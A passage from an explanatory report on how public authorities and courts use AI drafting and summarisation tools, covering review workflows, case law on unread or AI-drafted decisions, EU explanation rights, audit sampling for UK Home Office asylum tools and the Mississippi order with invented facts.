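An office can also use AI last, to check a finished draft. According to Midwest Frontier AI, a blog that examined the Minnesota trial, the trial compared using AI from the outset with using it only as a final editor. When all the students used Gemini 2.5 Pro to revise their memos at the end, weaker drafts often improved, but stronger ones sometimes got worse. Chance may explain part of this pattern, because memos with unusually high or low first marks tend to score closer to the average on a second marking. Still, an office can avoid the risk of making a good draft worse by asking the tool to list possible omissions rather than rewrite the decision.

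Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that screen design affects how much judges rely on a model's text. An interface can keep the model's draft closed until the officer has entered a provisional view, which is more reliable than an instruction in a manual.

The best order may differ for each part of a case. For the overpayment, an office could proceed as follows:

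1. Software applies the approved rule on time limits and builds a timeline with links to the original documents.
2. The officer reads the claimant's account and the key documents, then notes a provisional view on what the claimant could have noticed.
3. The tool's analysis opens, and the officer examines any point on which it differs from the note.
4. The officer decides on the exemption and any waiver and writes the central reasons.
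5. The tool lists evidence or arguments that the decision does not address, and the officer decides whether any of them matters.

If the officer and the tool both relied on the same timeline, their agreement in the third step is weaker evidence than it seems. The officer therefore needs to read at least the documents that could change the outcome, not just the software's account of them.

### Copilot in the immigration tribunals

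Britain's immigration judges may use AI before and after they decide. Eastern Eye reports that the judiciary has trained them to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. It can outline cases, index and summarise the parties' documents, build timelines and list the disputed issues, which judges can use to fill in a decision template. It can also compare a decision with summaries of the evidence and submissions and point out omissions. The instructions prohibit using AI for analysis, and judges remain solely responsible for their rulings.

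This division is sensible, but the tasks are less separate than they seem. Lord Justice Dingemans, the senior president of tribunals, said in a training video that judges come to hearings better prepared because the work has already been done. But a list of disputed issues shapes the judge's analysis. If an appellant says she fears both her government and her husband's family, and the list mentions only the government, a judge could analyse that issue carefully and never consider the other.

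The final check could repeat the mistake if Copilot compares the decision with summaries it also wrote. The fear of the family would be absent from both, so Copilot may find nothing missing. Comparing the decision with the original witness statement and grounds of appeal would be safer. Judges must issue their decisions within two weeks of the hearing, which leaves less time to reread the file and makes a quick check attractive. The Home Office, which makes the first decision on asylum claims, has its own AI tools, so an error could enter before the case reaches a judge.

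### Signs of rubber-stamping

Managers often look first at the time spent on each case. An officer who approves a 12-page draft in 40 seconds almost certainly did not read it. Longer times are harder to interpret. An experienced officer may settle a simple case in three minutes, while a screen may stay open for half an hour because the officer left the desk. Time targets can also make this evidence less reliable, because officers who know that the system flags anything under five minutes can wait before they click. Records of which original documents an officer opened are more informative, though an officer may open a document without reading it.

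The *override rate*, the share of a tool's proposals that the human decision-maker changes or rejects, can mislead. A low rate may just mean that the tool is good, and a high rate does not prove that reviewers were careful. In the example of 10,000 proposals, 1,000 of which are wrong, reviewers who catch 60 percent of the errors and spoil 2 percent of the correct proposals make 600 + 180 = 780 changes, an override rate of 7.8 percent. Reviewers who catch only 20 percent of the errors and spoil 580 correct proposals have the same override rate, but they leave 1,380 errors instead of 580.

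An office can separate these groups by having a second person decide a random sample of all cases, including those where the first person agreed with the tool, without seeing the draft or the first decision. Where the two people differ, a third should find out why, since the second person may be wrong.

The most direct way to test officers' attention is to plant errors in some drafts and count how many they catch. The result depends heavily on which errors the office chooses. Officers may spot a reference to a non-existent section at once but miss an omitted transitional clause, so a test made up of easy errors would make them seem more attentive than they are. They may also read more carefully when they suspect a test. Spreading the altered drafts over several months and using mistakes the tool has made would help with both problems.

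A small test gives only a rough estimate of any one officer's catch rate. Someone who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has an observed rate of 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 81 percent. For someone who catches 4 of 20, the range is about 6 to 44 percent, so even these two ranges overlap. The figures are therefore better for judging the whole process than for ranking staff. The test should also include correct drafts, to measure how often officers spoil them, and the system must block every draft with planted errors from reaching a claimant.

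## Signing, giving reasons and keeping the record

If software writes a letter and an officer sends it unread, it can be unclear whether anyone has decided the case. The Federal Court of Australia considered such a letter in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The letter came from a template, not AI, but an unread AI draft raises the same problem.

### An unread letter

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including about 335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, which it had discretion to do. The officer on the case spoke to both men, then entered some details into a template for bulk letters. In the resulting letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of 839,115 dollars, a "payout figure" that included interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out.

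Pintarich used the letter to get a bank loan and paid on time. The office later told him it had issued the letter by mistake, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel only part of the interest. He argued that the office had already used its power in his favour and could not use it again.

Two of the three judges ruled against him. They accepted that the letter naturally meant the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act, and the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so much. *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal.

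Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. He compared the case to one in which an officer dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. In his view, an agency should not be able to disown such a letter by pointing to what its officer privately had in mind. Kerr doubted the majority's view that the situation was unlikely to arise often, because officials increasingly work with automated systems.

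The majority's test protected the tax office from being bound by its own template letter. In principle, the same test could help a claimant who receives a demand that nobody at the authority read, since they could argue that no decision exists. But the claimant can rarely prove what the officer was thinking, while the authority has access to both the officer and the file. Kerr's approach is fairer to people who rely on official letters, but a clerical mistake would bind the authority until someone corrected it through a proper legal route.

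The test in *Pintarich* is also easy to meet. An officer who skims an AI draft and clicks "approve" has probably reached a conclusion, even if it is poorly considered, but the rules on how officials must use discretion require more than that.

### Rigid policies and other people's directions

Pintarich sued under Australia's Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, which allows a court to set aside a discretionary decision if the official applied a policy without regard to the merits of the particular case, or acted at the direction or behest of another person. English judges have developed similar rules.

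The leading English case on rigid policy is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). A government department gave grants for industrial equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed the policy because the department was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An authority may therefore have a policy on waivers, but its officers must be prepared to depart from it.

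In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to extract gravel from farmland, under a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

Suppose an AI tool recommends refusing a hardship waiver to everyone above a certain income, and an officer has followed it in all 200 cases. The number alone does not prove a breach. But if a claimant writes that she needs the money for a child's wheelchair, and the officer refuses without considering this, they have treated the tool's income limit as a rigid policy.

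It is less clear that the officer has acted under direction. Software is not "another person", so the Australian wording does not obviously cover its recommendations, though it could cover a manager who tells staff to follow the tool. Requiring officers to justify every departure from the tool is milder but still makes it easier to agree, so an office should ask for a short reason whether the officer agrees or departs. Neither rule affects the time limit in the overpayment case, which leaves no discretion.

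### What lawyers answer for

Lawyers have a more personal responsibility, as the High Court's decision in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) illustrates. Ayinde wanted the council to house him while it reviewed a decision about his homelessness. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. She also wrongly wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 required the council to house him, although the section says only that it "may" do so.

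The barrister denied using AI for her research, and the court did not determine whether she had. It reasoned that she had either deliberately cited false cases or used AI and lied about it, and that either would be contempt of court. It decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about her supervision. It referred her and the supervising solicitor at the law centre to their regulators. An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. The court cleared the paralegal who had sent the emails about the case, because she had followed her supervisor's instructions throughout.

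In a second case heard at the same time, a solicitor had relied on research by his own client, who had used AI tools among other sources. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that do not exist, and one of these bore the name of the judge who was reading the papers. The High Court of Justice held that lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research must check it, just as they must when they rely on a trainee's work. Heads of chambers and managing partners must also take practical measures, since publishing guidance had not been enough. The Upper Tribunal has introduced a practical measure of its own, a signed confirmation for cited authorities.

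The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) reaches similar conclusions under its model rules of conduct. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. It says the amount of checking can depend on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not need to read every contract that it summarises. For court filings, the opinion says lawyers should check the citations and analysis, correct misstatements of law and add any missing controlling authorities. Managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that staff follow them.

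A benefits officer usually has no professional regulator, and the authority answers to the claimant for the officer's mistakes. But the principle about other people's work still applies. An officer who signs a decision should not be able to blame the colleague who ran the search, and a team leader who only forwards drafts should not be recorded in the file as a reviewer.

### What reasons must show

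The House of Lords summarised the standard for giving reasons in planning decisions in *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004). Reasons can be brief, but a reader must be able to understand why the official decided as they did and what they concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". The required detail varies between areas of law, but a claimant deciding whether to appeal needs at least this much.

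In the overpayment case, the main disputed issue is what the claimant could have noticed. Suppose the authority had entered the claimant's income wrongly although the claimant had reported it correctly. A tool might produce this paragraph:

> We have carefully considered all the evidence and the relevant legislation. We notified you of the income used in your claim, so you should reasonably have been aware of the overpayment. It is therefore recoverable, and there are no grounds for waiver.

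An officer who had read the file could write:

> We paid you too much in May 2022 because we entered your income wrongly. You had reported it correctly, so this was official error as regulation 2 defines it. We are still in time to recover the money, because regulation 5 of the 2026 amending regulations keeps the six-year limit for overpayments made before 1 April 2026. But you do not have to repay it if you could not reasonably have known that we had overpaid you. Our letter of May 2022 showed the wrong income, but we sent it to the address you had left in April. You told me you never received it, and I accept this because our records confirm the move. The extra amount was small and your payments often varied, so the payment itself would not have alerted you. You do not have to repay the money, and I did not need to consider a waiver.

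The authority could send the first paragraph to almost anyone with an overpayment. It treats sending a letter as proof that the claimant knew, and it mentions waiver without any facts about the household. The second paragraph names the applicable version of the time limit, states the legal test and deals with the evidence on both sides. A reviewer who disagreed could point to the sentence they thought was wrong. If the officer had found against the claimant, the reasons would have had to explain why the wrong address made no difference.

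Good reasons used to be fairly strong evidence that someone had thought about the case, because they took effort to write. A language model that has the file can now write them too, including the sentence "I accept this", which is true only if the officer weighed the claimant's account. Officers should therefore write the findings on disputed points themselves, and a manager can occasionally ask an officer to explain a recent decision without looking at the draft.

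### The right to an explanation

Two EU laws give people a right to know how software contributed to a decision. One of them, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU's highest court interpreted this phrase in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract after the company's automated check. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was in fact good.

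*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, states that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

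A language model's draft is harder to explain than a credit score. An authority can list the personal data it gave the tool and the legal texts the search returned. It can also change one fact, such as the address on the letter, and generate the draft several times to see whether the conclusion changes. Asking the model to explain its draft is much less reliable, because the explanation may not reflect how the draft was produced.

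The second right covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. Under *Article 86* of the AI Act, a person can ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on the output of a high-risk AI system. This covers most kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

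An authority could use its officer's independence as an argument against giving this explanation. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171* describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on AI output, a word that does not appear in Article 86. The authority might say that its officer merely consulted the draft. It would then have to show what else the decision was based on, which would require a good record.

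The starting date is also uncertain. Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, and the EU did not postpone it. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. An authority could argue that until then no system is high-risk for the purposes of Article 86. A claimant could reply that legislators left the article's date unchanged when they postponed the others.

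### Telling the parties that AI was used

People can ask for an explanation of an AI-assisted decision only if they know that AI was used. From December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations to tell people when an Annex III high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Elsewhere, authorities and courts can often choose whether to disclose their use of AI.

Disclosing the use of AI helps people know which mistakes to look for. A claimant who knows that software summarised the file can check whether the summary mentions, for example, a change of address. Disclosure can also prevent disputes like *LaPaglia v. Valve*, where a party had to infer the use of AI from the arbitrator's travel plans.

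One argument against disclosure is that judges do not usually list their clerks' contributions. The official AI guidance for judges in England and Wales similarly says that they are not generally obliged to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. Disclosure might also make sound decisions look less fair, because people rate algorithmic decisions as less fair than human ones. If every letter carries the same notice because the office's word processor contains AI, readers will learn to ignore it.

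These objections are strongest against vague notices. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by a European consumer group, argues that people need more than the fact that AI was used, including the system's purpose and the specific data. An authority could disclose any use that affected the facts, the law or the outcome, and leave out spelling correction. In the overpayment case, one sentence would be enough: "Software searched the regulations and drafted an analysis; I checked both and changed its conclusion about the letter." Under Opinion 512, lawyers similarly need not tell clients about every use of AI, but should disclose it if the client asks or if its output will influence a significant decision in the case.

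### What the file should hold

The record should let someone who was not there reconstruct what the tool supplied and what the officer did with it.

| Entry | In the overpayment case |
|---|---|
| Question asked | "Can we recover an overpayment from May 2022?", with the date and the versions of the tool and model |
| Texts returned | The time limit as in force from 1 April 2026, and the exemption for official error; no transitional clause |
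| Checks made | The officer opened the amending regulations on the official site, found the transitional clause and read the file note about the move |
| Changes to the draft | Time limit corrected from three years to six; finding about the letter reversed, with the reason |
| Who decided | The officer's name, the date and the legal power used |

Software can log the question, the texts and the original draft automatically, so officers need to record only their checks and reasons. If they leave the draft unchanged, they should still write a sentence saying what persuaded them. Otherwise the file will look the same whether they studied the draft or ignored it.

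Notes made at the time can settle a dispute years later. In *Pintarich*, the officer had written on the Friday before the letter that Pintarich should pay the tax "whilst we consider" the interest, which supported the finding that the officer had not decided about the interest. In *Ayinde*, internal emails and notes of calls cleared the paralegal, because they showed that the barrister had drafted an email that seemed to be the paralegal's work. The barrister had deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice, so she could not show the court where the false cases came from.

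The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short for many benefit cases. The authority in the overpayment case can demand money back six years after paying it, and the claimant can appeal only after that demand. The authority should keep the record at least until the time for appeals and later corrections has passed, and restrict access because the questions and drafts contain personal details.

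## Monitoring a tool in use: AI in UK asylum decisions

A good record lets a reviewer reconstruct one case, but to learn whether a tool stays reliable over thousands of cases, an authority has to check samples of the tool's output for as long as staff use it. Britain's Home Office is an unusually well-documented example because it published an evaluation of two AI tools for asylum cases before putting both into routine use.

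### What the two tools do

People who claim asylum explain in an interview why they would be in danger at home. A caseworker weighs that account against information about the country and decides whether to grant protection.

*Asylum Policy Search* is a retrieval tool for the second kind of material. The caseworker types a question, and the tool finds and summarises passages from the department's country policy and information notes. According to the Home Office's *CPIN Purpose methodology and use*, these notes contain evidence about a country and an assessment that guides decisions. They are not legislation.

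The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer. Johari (2026) argues that the tool reconstructs the applicant's account rather than retrieving it. If the summary leaves out a threat the applicant described, checking the law will not reveal the omission.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who had a tool with caseworkers who did not. Each tool had its own pilot in two decision-making units.

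| | Policy search | Case summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | October to December | May to June, then September to October |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 50 | 60, then 45 |
| Caseworkers without it | 30 | 15, then 15 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 270 | 334 |
| Cases logged without it | 214 | 95 |
| Average time saved per case | 37 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Survey replies analysed | 39 | 26 |

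Caseworkers saved about 12 of the 37 minutes when preparing for the interview and 25 when writing the decision. The 23 minutes saved on reviewing transcripts was a 32 percent reduction, so caseworkers without summaries must have needed about 72 minutes for that task.

Staff had mixed opinions. Of those who answered the survey on policy search, 79 percent were confident that it represented the country notes accurately and 5 percent were not, but only 54 percent said they would keep using it. For the summaries, 65 percent would keep using them, although 23 percent were not fully confident in the information and only 42 percent thought they got the right amount. These percentages describe very few people, since the 23 percent is six caseworkers and the 5 percent is two.

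Some users also complained that the summaries gave no references to the transcript. The designers had left these out to keep the pilot technically simple. Without them, a caseworker who doubts a sentence has to search the transcript for its source, which uses up some of the time the summary saved.

Assessors reviewed a sample of decisions from each group and recorded the results in Calibre, the department's quality assurance system. Decisions made with and without the tools passed at similar rates. The assessors attributed none of the failures in the summarisation pilot to the tool.

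### What the pilots could not show

Technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The quality check therefore covered caseworkers who used summaries that a specialist had approved, and it could not show what happens when a caseworker receives a faulty one. The 23-minute figure also excluded the specialists' time.

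The evaluation does not give the number of decisions in the quality sample or the proportions that passed. Even if assessors had reviewed every logged case in the summarisation pilot, the difference in pass rates between the two groups would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a moderate fall in quality could easily have gone unnoticed.

Over-reliance was even harder to detect, because the evaluators mainly asked caseworkers about it. None of those interviewed about the summaries felt that a summary had influenced their decision. But people are bad at noticing this kind of influence, and a caseworker who never learned of a fact the summary left out could not report that the omission had mattered.

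The Home Office acknowledged several of these limits. It had chosen the units because they were available, and the methods relied on self-reporting. It recommended correcting known limitations before a full roll-out, monitoring continuously in the early stages and carrying out a full evaluation after deployment.

### From pilot to routine use

All asylum caseworkers had access to policy search by July 2025. Tuckett (2026), the independent inspector of the Home Office's immigration work, reported soon afterwards in *An inspection of asylum casework* that the tool's effectiveness and reliability "were varied". In a survey his office ran that summer, 38 percent of 252 caseworkers had used policy search and 56 percent had used no AI tool. Of the 138 who rated the AI tools they had used, 72 agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, and 21 disagreed.

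About 15 percent had used other AI tools. Inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews, although the department does not permit Copilot for this work. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. An authority that monitors only its approved tools will miss this kind of use.

The summarisation tool went live on 27 April 2026. In October, Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported what the group had learned about both tools from ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and freedom of information requests. Open Rights Group is a digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, and it wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. Its main findings were:

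- Home Office experts had checked 0.3 percent of the summaries generated between April and July.
- The error rate in those checks was higher than in the pilot.
- The department had no quality control for the text that policy search generates, and no plans for an independent audit.
- It had not published the prompts (the instructions given to the model) or told claimants when it used AI.

The group chose which facts to emphasise, and it sometimes claims more than its evidence supports. It says the tools are used in every asylum decision, but giving every caseworker a tool does not mean they all use it in every case. Still, if the group's count of summaries checked is wrong, the Home Office could correct it by publishing its own figures.

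*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 summaries (22 percent) failed the live checks. That is more than twice the pilot's rate, but the two figures may not be comparable because the department has not published the form its experts used to mark the summaries. A stricter form could explain part of the rise.

In the pilot, specialists removed the faulty summaries they found before a caseworker could read them. When experts check only 0.3 percent of summaries, nearly all the faulty ones reach caseworkers unmarked.

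Open Rights Group says both tools run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is much weaker than today's best models. A newer model might well write better summaries, but the Home Office would need to measure that too.

### The ministers' answer

The government responds to such criticism by emphasising the caseworker's role. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a written parliamentary answer, says that decision-makers cannot use the summarisation tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding. A Home Office spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) said that trained caseworkers make the decisions, and promised updated evaluations.

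This answer explains who decides but contains little about the accuracy of what that person reads. When an MP also asked how the department keeps inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, Norris gave the same answer word for word. That answer mentions quality checks on interviews and decisions but no screening of summaries. Eight days earlier, in reply to another question about error rates, Norris had given the 9 percent figure from the pilot.

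The duty to read everything would be a strong safeguard if caseworkers had time to follow it. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing co-written by an Open Rights Group campaigner, objects that caseworkers do not have to verify AI output against the original material. This can be true even if they have to read everything, because a caseworker may read the transcript in May and the summary in July, then write the decision from the summary without comparing the two.

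The promised time savings depend on what caseworkers skip reading. A caseworker who conducted the interview and needs a reminder of it can reasonably use a summary to save 23 minutes. A caseworker who is new to the case and reads all 50 pages, as the rule requires, saves much less time. The inspection gives some reason to worry that caseworkers new to a case will skip the full reading, since 84 percent of surveyed caseworkers thought senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output over its quality.

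The existing quality checks are a weak substitute for checking the tool. Tuckett found that the Home Office aimed to sample 2 percent of decisions. Some units had not carried out the required checks on their assessors' work, and where senior caseworkers did check it, only 38 percent of the results were satisfactory. The Home Office calculated that 62 percent of decisions met its standard in the year to October 2025, while the inspectors calculated 54 percent, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. With that much uncertainty about overall quality, the department would struggle to notice if a tool changed it by a few percentage points.

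In a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, barristers argue that the law may require better evidence. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* explains that public bodies have a duty to make adequate inquiries before they act. The barristers think the Home Office could breach this duty if it does not properly assess the tools' accuracy and their effect on decisions. They wrote for a campaigning client and their view does not bind a court, but the standard they describe is close to what the department's own evaluation recommended.

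### How many cases to check

What the experts' sample can reveal depends on how many cases they checked and how they chose them. The small share they checked, 0.3 percent, is a poor guide to this.

If an office checks *n* cases at random and the true error rate is *p*, its estimate will usually fall within a margin *d* of the truth. For 95 percent confidence, it needs

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

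cases. With an error rate of 9 percent and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 × 0.91 / 0.0004, or about 790 cases. The total number of summaries hardly affects the answer. An office that produced 70,000 summaries would need about 780 of them, which is 1.1 percent, and one that produced only 5,000 would still need about 680, or nearly 14 percent.

The 203 live checks are therefore more informative than one would expect from the 0.3 percent figure. If the experts chose them at random, the true failure rate was probably between 17 and 28 percent, well above the pilot's 9 percent. To estimate a rate that high to within two percentage points, they would need to check about 1,660 cases.

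If the experts did not choose cases at random, a larger sample would not correct any bias in the estimate. Summaries that caseworkers report to a feedback inbox will contain more errors than average, and only errors that somebody noticed. Cases from one experienced unit may contain fewer errors than average. An office should therefore have software draw the sample from a log of everything the tool produced, and staff should not be able to swap a long or difficult case for an easier one.

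An office that finds no errors in *n* cases can't assume the tool makes none, just as in a test before adoption. The error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, the rate *p* at which the chance of finding no errors, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5 percent. Finding no errors in 50 summaries therefore rules out only rates above about 6 percent.

The same limit applies to small groups of claimants. If 3 percent of claimants come from one country, a random sample of 790 would include about 24 of them. Even if all 24 summaries were correct, the error rate for that country could be as high as 12 percent. Interviews in less common languages may well produce worse transcripts and summaries, so an office should check extra cases from such groups and weight the results to get the overall rate.

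### A monitoring plan

The plan below would suit the two asylum tools, and a benefits office could adapt it. Its numbers are illustrative, and an authority should set its own before monitoring starts. A serious error here means a missing or wrong statement that could change the outcome of the claim.

| What to monitor | Method | When to stop or restrict the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Interview summaries | 200 a month, drawn at random | 16 or more contain a serious error |
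| Policy answers | 200 a month, checked against the full country notes | 16 or more contain a serious error |
| Changes in law and policy | A fixed set of questions on the day of each change | Any answer relies on replaced guidance |
| Decisions and appeals | Comparison with a random tenth of cases decided without the tools | Results are worse with the tools by more than chance would explain |
| New model, prompt or search method | The test the office used before adoption | The new version fails |

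In a random audit, the auditor should read the transcript and list the facts that matter before opening the summary. At 72 minutes per transcript, 200 audits a month would take 240 hours. If caseworkers used the tool in 5,000 cases a month and saved 23 minutes on each, they would save about 1,900 hours, so the audits would take up roughly an eighth of the time saved. An office that cannot spare that much time should use the tool in fewer cases.

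Audits of summaries don't reveal whether caseworkers catch the errors. For that, the office still needs planted errors and independent second decisions.

**Legal updates.** On 14 April 2026, in *AH, AK & AJ*, the Upper Tribunal replaced all its earlier country guidance on Iraq, including its rulings on identity documents and safe return. By then, Policy search had been in use for months. A tool that searches country notes can keep giving the old position until someone revises the notes. A named lawyer should watch for such rulings and block or label answers about the country on the same day. After the notes change, the lawyer can ask the tool the fixed questions again and remove the block or label if the answers are right.

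The notes themselves may also be wrong. Outside experts already review some of them for the borders inspector, as EIN's *Home Office country information on Afghanistan and Colombia* describes. Alsherif and Deen want the same advisory group to consider AI summaries of country information. This seems sensible because its experts know what a summary should not leave out.

**Appeal outcomes.** Appeals give an outside judgement on refusals. London Loves Business' *UK asylum bedlam* reports that 42 percent of people who challenge a refusal win their appeal, and a further 22 percent receive refugee status after the Home Office withdraws its decision. But these rates also reflect new evidence, changes in the law and the quality of representation. Appeal outcomes arrive late, and they do not reveal mistaken grants because claimants do not appeal against them.

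A tribunal can also repeat the original error. Human Trafficking Search's *UK Home Office used “AI-hallucinated” evidence to deny asylum* describes a Moroccan woman whose asylum refusal relied on a country note that apparently never existed. The court that heard her first appeal relied on the same note, and only a higher court objected. The use of AI is an allegation in this case, but looking up the note's title and date before sending the refusal would have caught the problem either way.

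Deciding a random tenth of cases without the tools makes appeal results easier to interpret, because changes in the law or in the mix of claimants affect both groups. The comparison takes time, since an office needs roughly 1,500 decided appeals in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in successful appeals from 42 to 47 percent. The office also needs data on appeal outcomes. When Tuckett inspected the department, a change of case management system had left it unable to tell its decision-making units how their appeals had ended.

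The limit of 16 serious errors in 200 suits an authority that will accept a true rate of serious errors of up to 5 percent. A tool at exactly 5 percent would reach the limit by chance in about 4 percent of months, and one at 3 percent almost never would. If the true rate rose to 10 percent, the audit would have an 86 percent chance of detecting it in the first month. This rule would have stopped the summarisation tool if just over a third of the 45 failures found in live checks of 203 summaries had been serious.

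Some faults need action before the monthly count. If the tool invents even one country note, or omits a claimant's second reason for fearing return from a summary, someone should immediately check other cases for the same fault. If it recurs, the tool should be switched off for that type of case until the cause is clear.

The person who can switch the tool off should not also be responsible for reducing the backlog, since stopping it will slow decisions down. Units also need enough staff to work without the tool, or they won't be able to stop using it when the limit is exceeded. In the pilot, caseworkers handled cases with rejected summaries in the ordinary way, so the fallback already exists. Switching the tool back on should require a new random sample that meets the limit, rather than an assurance from the supplier.

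## When a wrong decision has been issued

Some errors are discovered only after a decision has been issued. The authority then has to decide whether the decision still stands and how to correct it. *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a federal case in Mississippi, is a useful example because the judge explained in writing what had gone wrong in his office, and an appeals court later ruled on the consequences.

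### The Mississippi orders

In April 2025 Mississippi passed a law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. A group of teachers, students, parents and activist organisations sued, arguing that it violated their right to free speech and was too vague. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate blocked the law with a temporary restraining order, which lasts until the court can hold a fuller hearing.

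The order contained invented facts. PJ Media's *October’s Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), an opinion piece that attacks Wingate, gives the appeal court's list of them. The order named 11 plaintiffs and two defendants who were not in the complaint, and cited declarations (written evidence) from four people who did not exist or had never taken part. It also quoted words that are not in the statute and stated that the law had already ended programmes at three colleges.

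The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July, and Wingate replaced the order the next day. The original disappeared from the docket, the court's public record of the case. According to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*, the state then asked him to restore the original order and explain the errors, which it said were too substantial to be typographical. He refused on 1 August. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations* reports that he relied on a rule that lets judges correct clerical mistakes and oversights.

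The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of another federal appeals court. Vance and Bose (2025), in *AI ruling?*, reported on 28 July that they could not find the case. Three weeks later, Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the law until a final ruling. The injunction incorporated the corrected order by reference, so a case that does not exist supported a second decision. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a commentary on a conservative site, quotes the appeal court as saying that the false citation came to light at its own hearing. That hearing was in August 2026, 13 months after Vance and Bose's article.

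On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, vacated (cancelled) the injunction and sent the case to a different judge.

### The missing safeguards

A year earlier, Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, had asked Wingate to account for the errors. In his reply, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool, to combine information from the docket into a draft. Drafts in his office normally went through several levels of review, including citation checks, but this one did not. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight". He did not say whether he had read the draft before it became an order.

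| What went wrong | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The draft contained invented parties, declarations and effects of the law | A comparison of every factual statement with the complaint and the evidence |
| It quoted words that are not in the statute | A word-for-word comparison with the official text |
| An unreviewed draft became an order | A filing system that rejects anything the judge has not approved |
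| The corrected order cited a nonexistent case | A full check of the replacement, including parts nobody had complained about |
| The injunction adopted the corrected order | A new check of any earlier text that a decision relies on |
| The public could no longer see the original | A copy on the docket, marked "withdrawn" |
| Nobody explained why the order still stood | New reasons that use only real evidence |

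Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft before it reaches him, and staff to print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases would have exposed *Cousins*, but not the invented parties or the false quotations from the statute. The second clerk could find those by opening the complaint and the statute, as the judge in *Cork* did with the invented insolvency rule.

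Neither measure directly prevents the failure Wingate identified, because a draft that skipped several levels of review could skip one more. Wingate also does not mention *Cousins* in his letter, though it was still part of the injunction when he wrote it. Apparently nobody had applied the new check to the orders already in force.

### Legal errors that AI does not explain

The Fifth Circuit also found legal errors that no citation check would have caught. The plaintiffs wanted to block parts of the law in general, rather than only as applied to particular people. In *Moody*, the US Supreme Court set out two steps for such a free speech challenge. The judge first determines what the law covers, then whether its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

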